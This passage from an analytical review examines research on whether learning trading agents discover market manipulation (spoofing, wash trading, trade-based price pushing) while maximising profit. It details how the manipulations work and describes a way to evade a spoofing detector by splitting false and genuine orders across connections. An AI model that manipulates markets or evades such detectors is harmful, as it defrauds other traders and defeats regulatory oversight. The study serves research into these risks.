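On rare days the learner lost very large sums. Byrd guesses that someone traded with its false bids, which would have left it holding far more shares than usual. He did not trace the losses to particular trades, but the guess is plausible, and the agents he later trained to avoid spoofing had no such losses. The same risk may explain why the learner's profit halved when its false bids grew from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, even though the book readers lost more. A larger bid that trades by accident can leave the learner with more unwanted shares.

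### Did the agent discover spoofing?

Byrd did not try to steer the agent towards spoofing. Nothing in the reward favoured false bids, and each action is ordinary by itself. Any firm that built a trading agent would probably let it bid below the market, move its bids when the price changed, and cancel them.

Still, the agent's actions and the facts it was given suited spoofing rather well. The fixed spoofing policy uses all six actions, while the honest one needs only four and never places a bid below the market. One action replaces old bids with new ones in a single step, and one of the seven facts is whether the market has moved away from the agent's bids. Before training began, Byrd had checked that his table could hold either strategy and that either would be profitable. He also correctly hypothesized that the unrestricted agent would learn to spoof.

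Because the bid size was fixed, the agent never had to find out that false orders work better when they are large. If it picked among the six actions at random, the sequence "buy, bid, sell" would come up on average once in 216 tries. If it also had to choose among ten sizes and ten distances for the bid, any particular version of that sequence would come up once in 21,600. More than one version would work, so the real difference is smaller than a hundredfold, but the search would still be much harder.

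With bids for 1,500 shares, nine of the book readers each lost over half a million dollars a day but kept using the same rule. A real firm would switch off the program or change it. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, fewer traders read the book once a spoofer was present. Spoofing might therefore survive in a market that adapts, but it would probably be less profitable.

The advantage from spoofing was also easy to find because it was so large. At its best, the unrestricted learner earned about 300 times as much as the restricted one. Even a crude method can find an advantage that large in ten days of training, but it might well miss a modest one. Byrd showed that spoofing beat the honest strategies he tried, but not that it was optimal, which would require comparing it with every other policy the table could hold.

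### Models that start with the spoof

Other researchers have given their agents far more help. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants to build up holdings of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The trader moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. A step up means buying more of the first contract, a step to the right means buying more of the second, and the goal is the top right corner. The middle cell of the top row is blocked to represent a contract that nobody is offering to trade.

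Every honest move has a manipulative version. If the trader is in the top left corner and makes a manipulative purchase, the blockage moves to the bottom row and the trader steps into the free cell. The grid contains no other traders to mislead, so the spoof succeeds because of the grid's rules.

Spoofing was worthwhile because it shortened the route to the goal. From the top left corner, the honest route took four moves (down, right, right and up), while the route with a spoof took two. Honest and manipulative moves between cells each cost one unit, so the spoof saved two units. The researchers then added a fine by raising the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53 units. A spoof now cost 3.53 units more than an honest move and still saved only two units by shortening the route, and honest moves became the best choice everywhere on the grid.

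Making spoofs unreliable worked less well, because some manipulative actions remained among the best available even when a spoof shifted the blockage only one time in ten. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues note that these actions were mostly in places where the contracts were easy to trade anyway.

They computed the trader's best actions by value iteration, which starts from a complete list of the rules and rewards, so the trader did not learn by trial and error. They also say they chose this grid because on others "manipulative behavior may not emerge" as the best choice. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* likewise criticizes the model for assuming the mechanism of manipulation and leaving the agent to decide when to use it.

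A second test in the 2015 paper has a similar weakness. Over 92-day stretches of rising share indexes, spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. The prices were historical, so spoofing's extra return must reflect the researchers' assumptions about its effect.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, used a proper simulated market with 12 traders that read the order book, like those in Wang and colleagues' simulations. But their spoofer bids for 200 units just below the best bid every time it enters the market. Training changes only the price at which it offers a single unit for sale, so the agent gets better at profiting from a spoof but has no way to stop spoofing. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their set-up a "predefined manipulative action space".

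Byrd's result is stronger evidence of learned manipulation than either of these, because his agent could have ignored its passive bids and traded honestly.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest thing to a replication is *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project at Byrd's college, supervised by Byrd. It used the same simulator but replaced the table with a neural network (a deep Q-network) that could take in exact prices. When the agent could place and cancel limit orders, it again learned to spoof. In one example, it trained for 45 simulated days and then made a profit over five days of testing.

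However, the network also "often learned to act profitably without spoofing". Warlick suspects that the network could infer more about hidden parts of the market, such as how the market maker behaves. He does not report how often each outcome occurred or which earned more. If honest strategies are often profitable enough for a more capable learner to settle on, spoofing is only one possible result of training for profit, and the simple table may have made it look more inevitable than it is.

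Warlick also found a weakness in the detector. Several agents working for one firm could send the false bids through one connection to the exchange and the genuine sales through another. The detector would then have to check combinations of connections as well as single ones, and twenty connections have more than a million combinations.

In *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, Dasgupta, another Bowdoin student, looked for a different offence, front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order that it knows is coming. He did not clearly find it. He trained one agent that could see a list of the clients' pending orders and another that could not. When the clients traded at random, the agent usually lost money. When they traded on estimates of what the share was worth, the agent did much better, but the results looked the same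 with and without the list. In a few cases the agent with the list bought or sold just before a client did the same, which Dasgupta says may be coincidence.

This is a useful but weak counterexample to the idea that a profit motive and an opportunity are enough, because Dasgupta does not report whether a hand-written front-runner would have made money in the same market. The agent may have failed to find a profitable strategy, or there may have been none to find. Byrd's preliminary test with a fixed spoofing policy makes his agent's discovery less surprising, but it rules out the possibility that his market had no profitable strategy to find.

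No group outside Bowdoin seems to have repeated the spoofing experiment by late 2026. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, concludes from the simulations so far that spoofing by such agents "arises often". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a handful of studies, some of which set out to build a spoofer. The paper describes Byrd's result more carefully, saying that the agent could find spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders.

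*Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) introduces a simulator that may make a more realistic test possible. It replays every order from real Nasdaq trading days and lets learning agents trade alongside them. Byrd lists inadvertent manipulation among the questions it could help answer. However, the recorded orders don't respond to the agent, so a false bid could fool only the programmed traders that a researcher adds.

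## In which markets does the most profitable strategy include spoofing?

Byrd showed that an agent could find a profitable spoof in one artificial market. García Arenas works out the conditions an order book must meet for the best strategy to include manipulation, and finds that all six Nasdaq stocks he tests meet them. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that a false order attracts other traders as strongly as genuine demand does, and manipulation seems to give a far smaller advantage than in Byrd's market.

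### The market maker's problem

The model first appeared in the 2023 working paper by Cartea and colleagues, and the 2025 thesis contains a revised version. A market maker acts at fixed intervals, for example once a second. Its state consists of its inventory *q*, which is negative if it has sold shares it does not own, and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can buy or sell one unit with a market order, place a limit order for one unit at the best bid or ask, place a large limit order at either price, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

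The market maker wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\left(Y_t-\alpha\,q_{t+1}^{2}\right)\right]$$

where *Y* is the change in its wealth at each step, *δ* discounts the future, and *α* measures how much it dislikes holding inventory. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. Because the penalty is squared, going from one unit to two adds 3*α*, while going from four to five adds 9*α*.

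At most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large order earns the same as a small one. The only difference is that the order book will probably lean towards the large order's side at the next step. The market maker therefore has no reason to prefer the large order except to make the book lean that way, which makes its motive easy to identify.

Real market makers can have honest reasons for placing large orders, but in the model a large order differs from a small one only in the tilt it adds, so it has no honest use. The learner therefore has less to discover than García Arenas implies by calling the individual actions innocuous.

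### How the sequence emerges

Suppose the market maker holds some shares. Doing nothing is never best, because a sell order might earn half the spread and would also reduce the inventory. Buying with a market order is worse still. García Arenas proves that the other five actions line up by inventory aversion, with four cutoffs between them:

| Inventory aversion | Best action when holding shares |
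|---|---|
| Below *α*₀ | Small limit order to buy |
| *α*₀ to *α*₁ | Large limit order to buy |
| *α*₁ to *α*₂ | Large limit order to sell |
| *α*₂ to *α*₃ | Small limit order to sell |
| Above *α*₃ | Market order to sell |

A market maker with little aversion to holding inventory keeps buying to earn the spread, while one with a strong aversion pays the spread to exit its position. The levels of aversion at which the best strategy changes depend on the state, and some of the ranges they define can be empty.

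For the same value of *α*, the best action can therefore be a large buy order when the book is sell-heavy and a sell order when it is buy-heavy. The market maker places the large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then does best by selling. It spoofs by applying the same policy twice, without anyone having programmed it to spoof.

Two conditions on fill probabilities, the chances that a limit order trades before the next step, do most of the work. In a buy-heavy book (BH), a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order. In a sell-heavy book (SH), the reverse must hold:

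$$p^{\text{sell}}_{BH}>p^{\text{buy}}_{BH}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^{\text{buy}}_{SH}>p^{\text{sell}}_{SH}$$

These are the estimates for Apple over one second:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, at the best ask | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |
| Buy, at the best bid | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |

Apple passes both tests, with 0.1910 against 0.1180 in a buy-heavy book and 0.2196 against 0.1048 in a sell-heavy one.

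For example, a market maker might hold one Apple share while the book is sell-heavy. A small buy order and a large one are equally likely to trade in the next second. In the second after that, a sell order has on average a 13.2% chance of trading if the buy order was small and the book moved as usual, but a 19.1% chance if the buy order was large and tilted the book.

The theorem also requires that a large order make the intended tilt more likely and the other two states less likely, and that the two favourable probabilities (0.1910 and 0.2196 for Apple) be fairly close.

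### The Nasdaq tests

García Arenas tested six stocks with data from April 2023, using time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. He estimated the fill probabilities by adding imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue and checking whether the recorded trades would have reached them.

The two main conditions hold in all 18 combinations of stock and interval. The requirement that the favourable probabilities be close holds in all but one, Microsoft at half a second. Manipulation is still possible there, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. García Arenas also found manipulation numerically when trading had a fixed end, when the price had a trend, when orders could go at three prices on each side, and when two units of the large order could trade.

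For each stock, the model has some range of *α* in which the best strategy includes manipulation. García Arenas derives an upper bound on that range, which is proportional to the spread. If the spread fell to zero, limit orders would earn nothing and market orders would cost nothing, so a market maker with unwanted shares would sell them immediately and have no reason to manipulate. In practice, spreads cannot fall that far. Cisco's and Intel's average 1.005 ticks, already close to the minimum of one tick.

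The upper bound is also a weak safeguard. For Apple at one-second steps, it is a penalty of about 11 cents a second for holding one share, while the spread is only 1.2 cents. García Arenas notes that anyone willing to make markets must have an *α* several orders of magnitude below the spread. An expected fine, which his model leaves out, might be a stronger deterrent. In a talk on a related model, Cartea (2020) reported that not spoofing is the best strategy when the expected fine is large enough.

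The theorem proves that manipulation is the most profitable strategy, but not by how much. The Apple estimates give a rough answer for a market maker with little aversion to holding inventory. If it never placed large orders and always quoted on the side more likely to trade, it would trade in about 18.2% of seconds. If it alternated large buy and sell orders, and every one of them tilted the book, it would trade in about 20.5%. Each trade earns half the spread, so manipulation would add about 13% to its income. A learning agent could miss this advantage much more easily than the far larger one in Byrd's market.

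### Two motives for the large order

A market maker that holds too many shares may place a large buy order only to make those shares easier to sell, which is spoofing in García Arenas's narrow sense. Or it may want the order to trade, so that it can resell the share it buys while the order book is weighted toward buying. The working paper called both spoofing.

García Arenas separates the two by comparing the market maker's expected future reward if the large order trades with its reward if the order does not. For a market maker holding two units of Amazon or Cisco in a sell-heavy book, the expected reward is higher if the order trades when *α* is below a certain value, and higher if it does not trade when *α* is above that value. Both cases occur within the range where manipulation is the best strategy. So under this definition, whether the program counts as a spoofer can depend on *α*,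 which its designer chose for reasons of risk.

The large orders in the model also trade far more often than those in the criminal cases. The theorem guarantees that a trader who holds shares in a sell-heavy book will manipulate. In that case, with Apple's figures, the large buy order has a 22% chance of trading within a second. Fewer than one in a thousand of Coscia's large orders traded in Chicago, partly because he cancelled them faster but also because he designed them to avoid trading. The learned strategy looks more like aggressive market making with a tilt than like the spoofing in those cases.

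### Would a false order work as well as a real one?

The fill probabilities have the same weakness as the Nasdaq order rates. They come from order books in which most imbalances had genuine causes, but the model assumes that an imbalance created by spoofing has the same effect as a genuine one.

A false tilt in the order book may improve the chance of a trade, relative to a neutral book, by less than a genuine tilt does. This difference matters a great deal when the edge from spoofing is small. On the Apple figures, a market maker who kept the book tilted with false orders would need about 65% of the genuine effect to earn as much as one who never placed them. Nobody has measured what share of the genuine effect false orders produce for these stocks.

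The three-way label for the book also omits information that other traders may use. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) predict price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. If real traders make similar distinctions, one huge order might influence them less than many small orders that add up to the same imbalance.

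García Arenas allows for large orders that fail to tilt the book. For most of the stocks, the highest failure rate at which his condition still holds is between 20% and 50%, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, it is between 4% and 20%. Their books rarely swing from one extreme to the other (at one-second steps, Cisco's does so about 3% of the time), and the theorem requires that a failed order produce the wrong extreme even less often. A theorem with a weaker requirement might allow for more failures.

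The risk that a large spoof order will be filled is harder to dismiss. To make an average Apple order book buy-heavy, a trader would have to add more than 600 shares at the best bid, and for Intel nearly 3,700. In the model, only one of those shares can trade, or two in the extension, but the average market order to sell Apple in a sell-heavy book is for 64 shares. A real spoofer could therefore end up with far more inventory than the model's market maker ever does, as Byrd's agent seems to have done on its worst days.

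Lastly, the theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy, which is plausible for a problem this small. If inventory cannot exceed five units long or short, as in the thesis's main examples, there are 33 states and 213 combinations of state and action, far fewer than in Byrd's table. But García Arenas computed the single market maker's strategy directly from the estimated probabilities, rather than having an agent learn it by trial and error. A commercial algorithm would have many more inputs, and Warlick's neural network, which also had more, often settled on honest strategies.

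### Two learning market makers

García Arenas then put two market makers in the same simulated market, one ten times as averse to holding inventory as the other. Each could see the order book's imbalance but not the other's inventory. In one version, each worked out its strategy as if it were alone. In another, they started from those strategies and kept training with Q-learning while trading against each other, until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 steps.

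The table shows how many times each of them placed a large order and followed it with an order on the other side, over 50 half-second steps. Both start with four units.

| Stock | Market maker | Alone | Together, trained separately | Together, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More averse | 14.5 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| Amazon | Less averse | 17.4 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| Cisco | More averse | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
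| Cisco | Less averse | 7.7 | 8.7 | 14.9 |

After the two market makers had learned together, the more averse one almost stopped placing manipulative orders, since it could wait for the other to tilt the order book and then trade on the favourable side. In the Amazon and Cisco simulations, fewer than 5% of large orders met a large order on the opposite side. García Arenas calls this coordination, but free-riding is a better description, because the two never communicate. The free-rider only has to learn that the book is often tilted in its favour even when it does nothing to tilt it. An investigator who looked for large orders followed by opposite trades would find almost none in the free-rider's account.

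The "alone" column reorders the thesis's figures, which appear to have been printed under the wrong headings. As printed, the more averse market maker scores 14.5 in one column and 17.4 in another for the same situation, trading Amazon alone from four units. Reordering the figures removes this contradiction, but it also removes the thesis's finding that learning together makes the less averse market maker manipulate more when both start with no inventory. For Amazon, the count hardly changes, from 32.4 to 32.1.

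The simulation also makes it easy for both market makers to benefit from the manipulation, because their orders never compete. Both can sell into the same buy-heavy book without reducing each other's chances of trading. In a real queue, the free-rider would take some of the trades that the manipulator would otherwise get.

### When other traders can stop reading the book

García Arenas concedes that fill probabilities may change as other traders adapt, and that the conditions would then need rechecking. But his test might not detect this adaptation. If traders learned to recognize false orders, genuine imbalances would still predict trades, so the measured probabilities could stay much the same even though spoofing had stopped working.

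Wang and colleagues studied how traders adapt to spoofing. They simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders, who could choose among seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that learn from it. The markets differed in how sharply the asset's underlying value moved and in how accurately traders could estimate it. For each market, the researchers looked for equilibria, which are mixtures of strategies where no trader would gain by switching. They then added a spoofer who kept a false order for 200 units one tick below the best bid, and looked for equilibria again. The false order was much larger than the book without the spoofer, which held an average of 12 units a side in the 28-trader markets and 30 in the 65-trader markets.

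Here are some results for 65 traders. Gains are the traders' combined gains from trading, excluding the spoofer's. A range means the search found more than one equilibrium.

| Shocks to value | Noise in estimates | Book readers, no spoofer | Book readers, spoofer | Gains, no spoofer | Gains, spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
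| High | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
| Low | High | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |

Reading the order book helps traders most when their own estimates of the underlying value are poor and that value is stable enough for recent orders to remain informative. It also usually makes prices track the underlying value more closely. In most of these markets, enough traders keep reading the book for a spoofer to be able to mislead them.

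The gains fall by about 5% in the market where the spoofer drives out every book reader. They fall mainly because traders stop using honest information. Elsewhere the gains fall by less than 1%, except in the last row, where they rise slightly.

Wang and colleagues measured the profit from spoofing by adding a trader that buys one unit at a low price, waits, and sells it at a higher one, with or without placing false bids in between. The false bids raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 (2%) in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 (9%) in the larger ones, so most of the profit came from ordinary trading. The gains were this small even though the trader could react infinitely fast, which kept its false bids from ever trading by accident.

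Traders can protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring only the second-best price level of the order book, where the false orders sit. In the market with medium shocks and noise, traders who did this earned an average of 655 when there was no spoofer, the same as those who read the whole book. The spoofer could move its orders further back, but they raised its profit less there. In the same market, a trader who could hold several units made 295 without spoofing, 356 with false bids just behind the best price, and 312 with false bids just behind the second-best.

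The strategy in García Arenas's model places the large order at the best price, so this defence would not stop it. Ignoring that level reduced the readers' average more, from 655 to 645.

An exchange could instead hide the best few price levels from everyone. In two of the three markets that Wang and colleagues tested, hiding one or two levels left traders better off because it made spoofing less profitable. In the third, where the underlying value moved sharply, traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from the protection against spoofing. Spoofers could send small test orders to find the hidden prices, but the effort and the risk of unwanted trades generally outweighed the gains.

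### Liquid markets are harder to spoof

A market is liquid if traders can buy and sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity by changing how a market maker placed its orders. The market maker offered to buy eight units and sell eight. They tried three sizes for the gap between its best bid and best ask, and three for the gap between its successive prices.

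The spoofer could vary only the price of its genuine sell order. The table shows the most profitable price, in ticks above the spoofer's estimate of the asset's value.

| Gap between successive prices | Bid-ask gap of 16 ticks | Bid-ask gap of 64 ticks | Bid-ask gap of 256 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

The spoofer made some profit in all nine markets. In the most liquid one, it did best by selling often for a small profit each time. In the least liquid one, it sold less often but at much higher prices, earned more overall, and did more harm to the traders who read the order book.

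The market maker's sell orders weaken the spoof in two ways. Traders who read the order book see plenty of offers near the true value, which offsets the impression of strong demand. If the price rises anyway, buyers take the market maker's cheaper offers first, so the spoofer has to cut its own price to sell.

Returning to the market more often raised a spoofer's profit more in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer who returned every 50 steps on average earned 34.5% more than one who returned about every 167 steps, compared with only 12.6% more in the least liquid market.

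These profits probably overstate what spoofing is worth. Gu and colleagues do not test the same seller without the false bid, and in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the seller earned most of the money without it. The traders who read the order book also cannot change strategy when they lose. Still, the result fits García Arenas's finding that a narrower spread leaves less room for manipulation, although the two models work quite differently.

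Studies of trading records only partly agree on where people spoof. García Arenas cites the Korean study by Lee, Eom and Park, in which spoofers favoured volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies, and a study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange, in which they favoured volatile, high-priced and heavily traded contracts. The Korean preference for smaller companies fits the liquidity result, since their shares are usually harder to trade, but the heavy trading in Taiwan does not obviously fit it. Spoofers favoured volatile markets in both studies, even though sharp price movements made traders less likely to read the order book in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. Spoofing may have caused some of the volatility in the trading records, because the Taiwanese study also found that it makes prices more volatile.

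## Can an agent learn to move prices by trading rather than by fake orders?

Hiding part of the order book can limit spoofing, but it does not stop trade-based manipulation, which uses real purchases and sales. Agents have learned this kind of manipulation in several simulated markets, but the design of the market or the reward usually made it easier to learn.

### Buying into a trend

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program could arrive at manipulation when its builder had no trading strategy in mind. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, instead of reinforcement learning. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The search began with 10,000 random lists and ran each one through a simulated market. It kept the 400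 most profitable, then produced the next generation by splicing lists together and changing some instructions at random. It ran for 1,500 generations, a total of 15 million market simulations.

Following the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. It then bought much less, but the price kept climbing because other traders were following the trend. Finally, it sold its shares for more than it had paid. The program could not place fake orders because each of its orders traded immediately at the best available price.

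Mizuta calls this "nothing but market manipulation". It would be hard to prove in a real market, because many honest traders also buy early in a rise and sell later. In this case, though, the program's own buying started the rise. Mizuta could check this by running the same market without the program, which no regulator can do.

He had also filled the market with traders who were easy to influence. Each of the 900 others forecast the price from a mix of its recent trend, its distance from the share's underlying value, and random noise. The weight on the trend could be as high as 100, but the weight on underlying value could be at most 1. Most of these traders would therefore keep buying a rising share long after it had become overpriced.

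### What changes when prices cannot respond

Mizuta then repeated the search with fixed prices, as in a backtest. This time the winning list consisted mostly of buys, because the price was below the underlying value, which the simulation used to value leftover shares. This is ordinary value investing, with no attempt to push the price up.

The other traders and their random choices were identical in both searches, so the only difference was whether the program's trades affected the price. An agent trained only on recorded prices cannot learn that pushing the price is profitable, because its trades don't change those prices.

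A careful firm has good reason to train its agent in a market where the agent's trades move prices, because an agent that has never experienced price impact will underestimate the cost of large trades. Firms usually fix this by adding price impact to the simulator or letting the agent keep learning from live trading, but either method could also teach it to manipulate prices.

The experiment has two large limitations. Every run used the same random numbers, so the search tuned its 800 instructions to one exact sequence of events, and they would probably be useless in any other. Mizuta also ran the whole learning process only once. He argues correctly that one success is enough to show that a program can discover manipulation, but we can't estimate from one run how often that would happen.

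### When a round trip pays for itself

Mizuta's program needed trend-followers to buy after it did. In theory, a trader can sometimes profit from its own price impact even if nobody else reacts.

Huberman and Stanzl gave the standard definition in 2004. A *round trip* is a series of trades that begins and ends with no holdings. If *v*ₜ is the number of units bought at step *t* (negative for sales) and *X* is the cash left at the end, price manipulation is possible when some schedule satisfies

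$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[X] > 0$$

This definition depends only on whether trading back and forth makes money on average when the price has no tendency to rise or fall by itself. It doesn't require intent or that anyone be misled.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo study a market of this kind in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. Each trade has two effects on the price. The permanent effect shifts the price for everyone afterwards:

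$$\text{price shift} = \theta\,|v|^{\delta}$$

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. The temporary effect worsens the price of that trade alone by *κ* times its size. The temporary cost of a trade therefore grows with the square of its size.

If *δ* is 1, the permanent effect is linear, so ten units move the price ten times as far as one. Buying ten units one at a time then raises the price as much as selling all ten at once lowers it. With the paper's other parameters, the expected result of any round trip is −0.00025 times the sum of the squared trade sizes, so every round trip loses money on average.

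The paper sets *δ* to 0.1, so a trade of ten units moves the price only 26% further than a trade of one. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that hardly push it back down.

### Working the two-speed schedule

The simplest manipulative schedule buys *α* units at each of the first *n* steps and sells the total evenly over the rest. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that its expected profit is

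$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \alpha^{1+\delta}A(n) - \alpha^{2}B(n)$$

where, with *s* for the number of selling steps,

$$B(n)=\kappa\,n\,\frac{n+s}{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(n)=\frac{\theta}{2}\,n\left[1+n-(s-1)\,(n/s)^{\delta}\right]$$

The first term is the gain from the trader's own permanent impact, and the second is the temporary cost. The gain exceeds the cost for small trades but not for large ones, because *α* to the power 1.1 shrinks more slowly than *α* squared as *α* falls.

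The paper uses 21 steps, with *θ* = 0.0001 and *κ* = 0.0003. Here is the best trade size for two choices of *n*:

| | Buy for 18 steps, sell over 3 | Buy for 20 steps, sell in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought at each step | 0.184 | 0.070 |
| Units sold at each step | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| Gain from own impact | 0.002316 | 0.001132 |
| Temporary cost | 0.001274 | 0.000623 |
| Expected profit | 0.00104 | 0.00051 |

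The trader earns the most when it buys for *n* = 18 steps. Buying for 20 steps earns only half as much because the trader then has to sell everything at once, which costs so much that it has to keep its position small.

These profits depend heavily on *δ*. If *δ* were 0.5, giving square-root price impact, the best two-speed schedule would earn about 0.00006, roughly 5% as much. Manipulation is therefore unusually profitable in the paper's market.

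### Learning the schedule from 500 attempts

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding a profitable schedule without knowing the impact parameters. The first method used the correct formula for price impact but estimated *θ*, *κ* and *δ* from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, each spread evenly over the 21 steps. It then computed the best schedule for those estimates.

The second was a reinforcement-learning agent that had no access to the formula. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the current price. One neural network chose the size of each trade, and another estimated how much reward would follow. The agent trained on 500 trading attempts.

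The table shows average profit over 1,000 new simulations, in ten-thousandths. The first two rows are benchmarks that used the true parameters.

| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed schedule | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Best schedule found by numerical search | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Formula fitted to 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Formula fitted to 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
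| Learning agent, 500 attempts | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At the highest volatility, no method produced a statistically significant gain because random price movements were too large relative to the profit. At the middle level, the agent did better than the formula even when the formula was fitted to ten times as much data. At the lowest level, the formula did better than the agent when fitted to 5,000 purchases, which were enough to estimate its parameters well.

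The fitted formula did so badly with little data because the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. If the parameter estimates are wrong and the formula trades too much, the temporary cost grows with the square of the error. The agent avoided these losses by trading cautiously.

That caution also explains why, at the middle volatility, the agent's profit was statistically significant but the numerically optimised schedule's was not, even though the schedule earned five times as much. The optimised schedule is profitable on average by construction, but it took larger positions, so its results varied more, and 1,000 simulations were too few to distinguish its profit from luck.

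The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. The agent could choose its own trades during training, including round trips, while the researchers fitted the formula to steady purchases. They repeated the fitting 100 times to average out random variation, but did not do the same for the agent's test results.

It is also unclear which volatility is realistic. The highest figure comes from Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and measures movement over a whole order, which lasts 0.39 of a trading day. But the simulation applies it at each of the 21 steps. The equivalent for a single step would be about 0.0037, close to the middle case. However, the researchers also scaled the impact parameters to the higher figure, so the middle case is not clearly realistic.

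### Did the reward dictate the pattern?

The trained agent bought for 20 steps, then sold everything at the final step. Its average profit of about 0.0005 matches that of the best two-speed schedule of that shape. However, the agent did not choose the final sale, because the simulation's rules forced it to finish with no holdings.

The reward for those steps was

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

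where *S* is the price. Buying costs money, so one would expect the first term to be negative for a purchase. Here it is positive, which means that the agent earned a reward for buying at every step. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this explains why it settled on buying. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end, which is equally profitable in this market because the price responds to sales and purchases in the same way.

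So the reward at least determined the direction. It may also explain the whole pattern, because rewarding the agent for buying and then forcing it to sell would produce this pattern in almost any market, whether or not it made money. Training the same agent with *δ* set to 1, where every round trip loses on average, would be a good test. If the agent still bought for 20 steps, the profit in the original market would be a side effect of the reward rather than something the agent had discovered. The paper does not include this test.

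There is some evidence on the other side. The agent could trade up to 15 units a step, but buying at a constant rate for 20 steps is profitable only below about 0.14 units a step. At 15 units a step, it would lose about 28, more than 50,000 times the best possible gain. The agent's trades shrank during training, and the spread of its results implies that it ended up buying roughly 0.05 units a step. The reward as printed does not explain why the trades became so small. If the price is near 1, as the volatility figures suggest, the purchase that maximises the single-step reward is far above the 15-unit limit.

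The agent therefore seems to have learned a suitable trade size, while the reward and the forced sale determined most of its strategy. This is weaker evidence of learned manipulation than Mizuta's result, where the search could put purchases and sales in any order and was scored only on profit.

### Repeated cycles over eight years

In a second study from July 2026, the agent can choose when to sell. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates one large institution and 20,000 private investors who tend to buy after the price has risen over five days. The institution starts with capital equal to a quarter of the value of all tradable shares.

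A small neural network with 530 adjustable numbers decided how much to buy and sell each day. The researchers tuned it by evolutionary search. They tested 40 versions in each of 800 generations and scored each version on its return over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years.

The best network repeated a cycle of about 222 days:

1. It bought heavily for about 26 days.
2. It bought and sold at the same time for about 38 days, which pushed the price higher.
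3. It sold gradually over about 130 days.
4. It waited about 28 days while the price returned to normal.

Over 20 test runs, the agent completed 8 to 11 cycles and made an average return of 37.7%, with a best of 51%. The average is only about 4% a year, but the share's price always drifted back towards a fixed value, so honest trading could earn little. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, and three simple trading rules lost between 0.6% and 3.9%.

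### How much help did the institution have?

The second phase of the cycle is wash trading, in which a trader buys from itself to create false activity. The researchers let the agent buy and sell on the same day and decided that such trades would always push the price up, so the agent did not have to invent this form of manipulation.

It does not seem to have been the source of the profit, though. The researchers took the trained network and removed features of the market one at a time:

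| Market | Average return | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.7% | 9 |
| Wash trades do not move the price | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| No daily limit on price changes | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| No concealment of the institution's selling | 37.1% | 8.8 |

The last row concerns another advantage the institution had in the original market. Private investors reacted only half as strongly to price trends while it was selling, as if it could hide its sales. Removing this advantage made no real difference either.

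The reward is a more serious concern. Zhou and colleagues describe it in the main text as the final return, but according to the supplement they also added a bonus for completing cycles. A network trained with that bonus did not learn on its own that cycles were worthwhile. They also trained a network without the bonus, and it still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made a higher profit. That network is the better evidence that optimizing for profit alone can lead to repeated manipulation.

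The private investors mattered very little. At the settings used, their combined demand was about 1/140 of the institution's, and networks trained with weaker or stronger herding earned similar profits. The institution seems to have exploited the formula that set the price, although the paper describes it as a predator that exploits predictable investors. Other traders had to take the opposite side of its trades, and in the model they could not refuse a bad price or learn from their losses.

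### Is square-root impact necessary?

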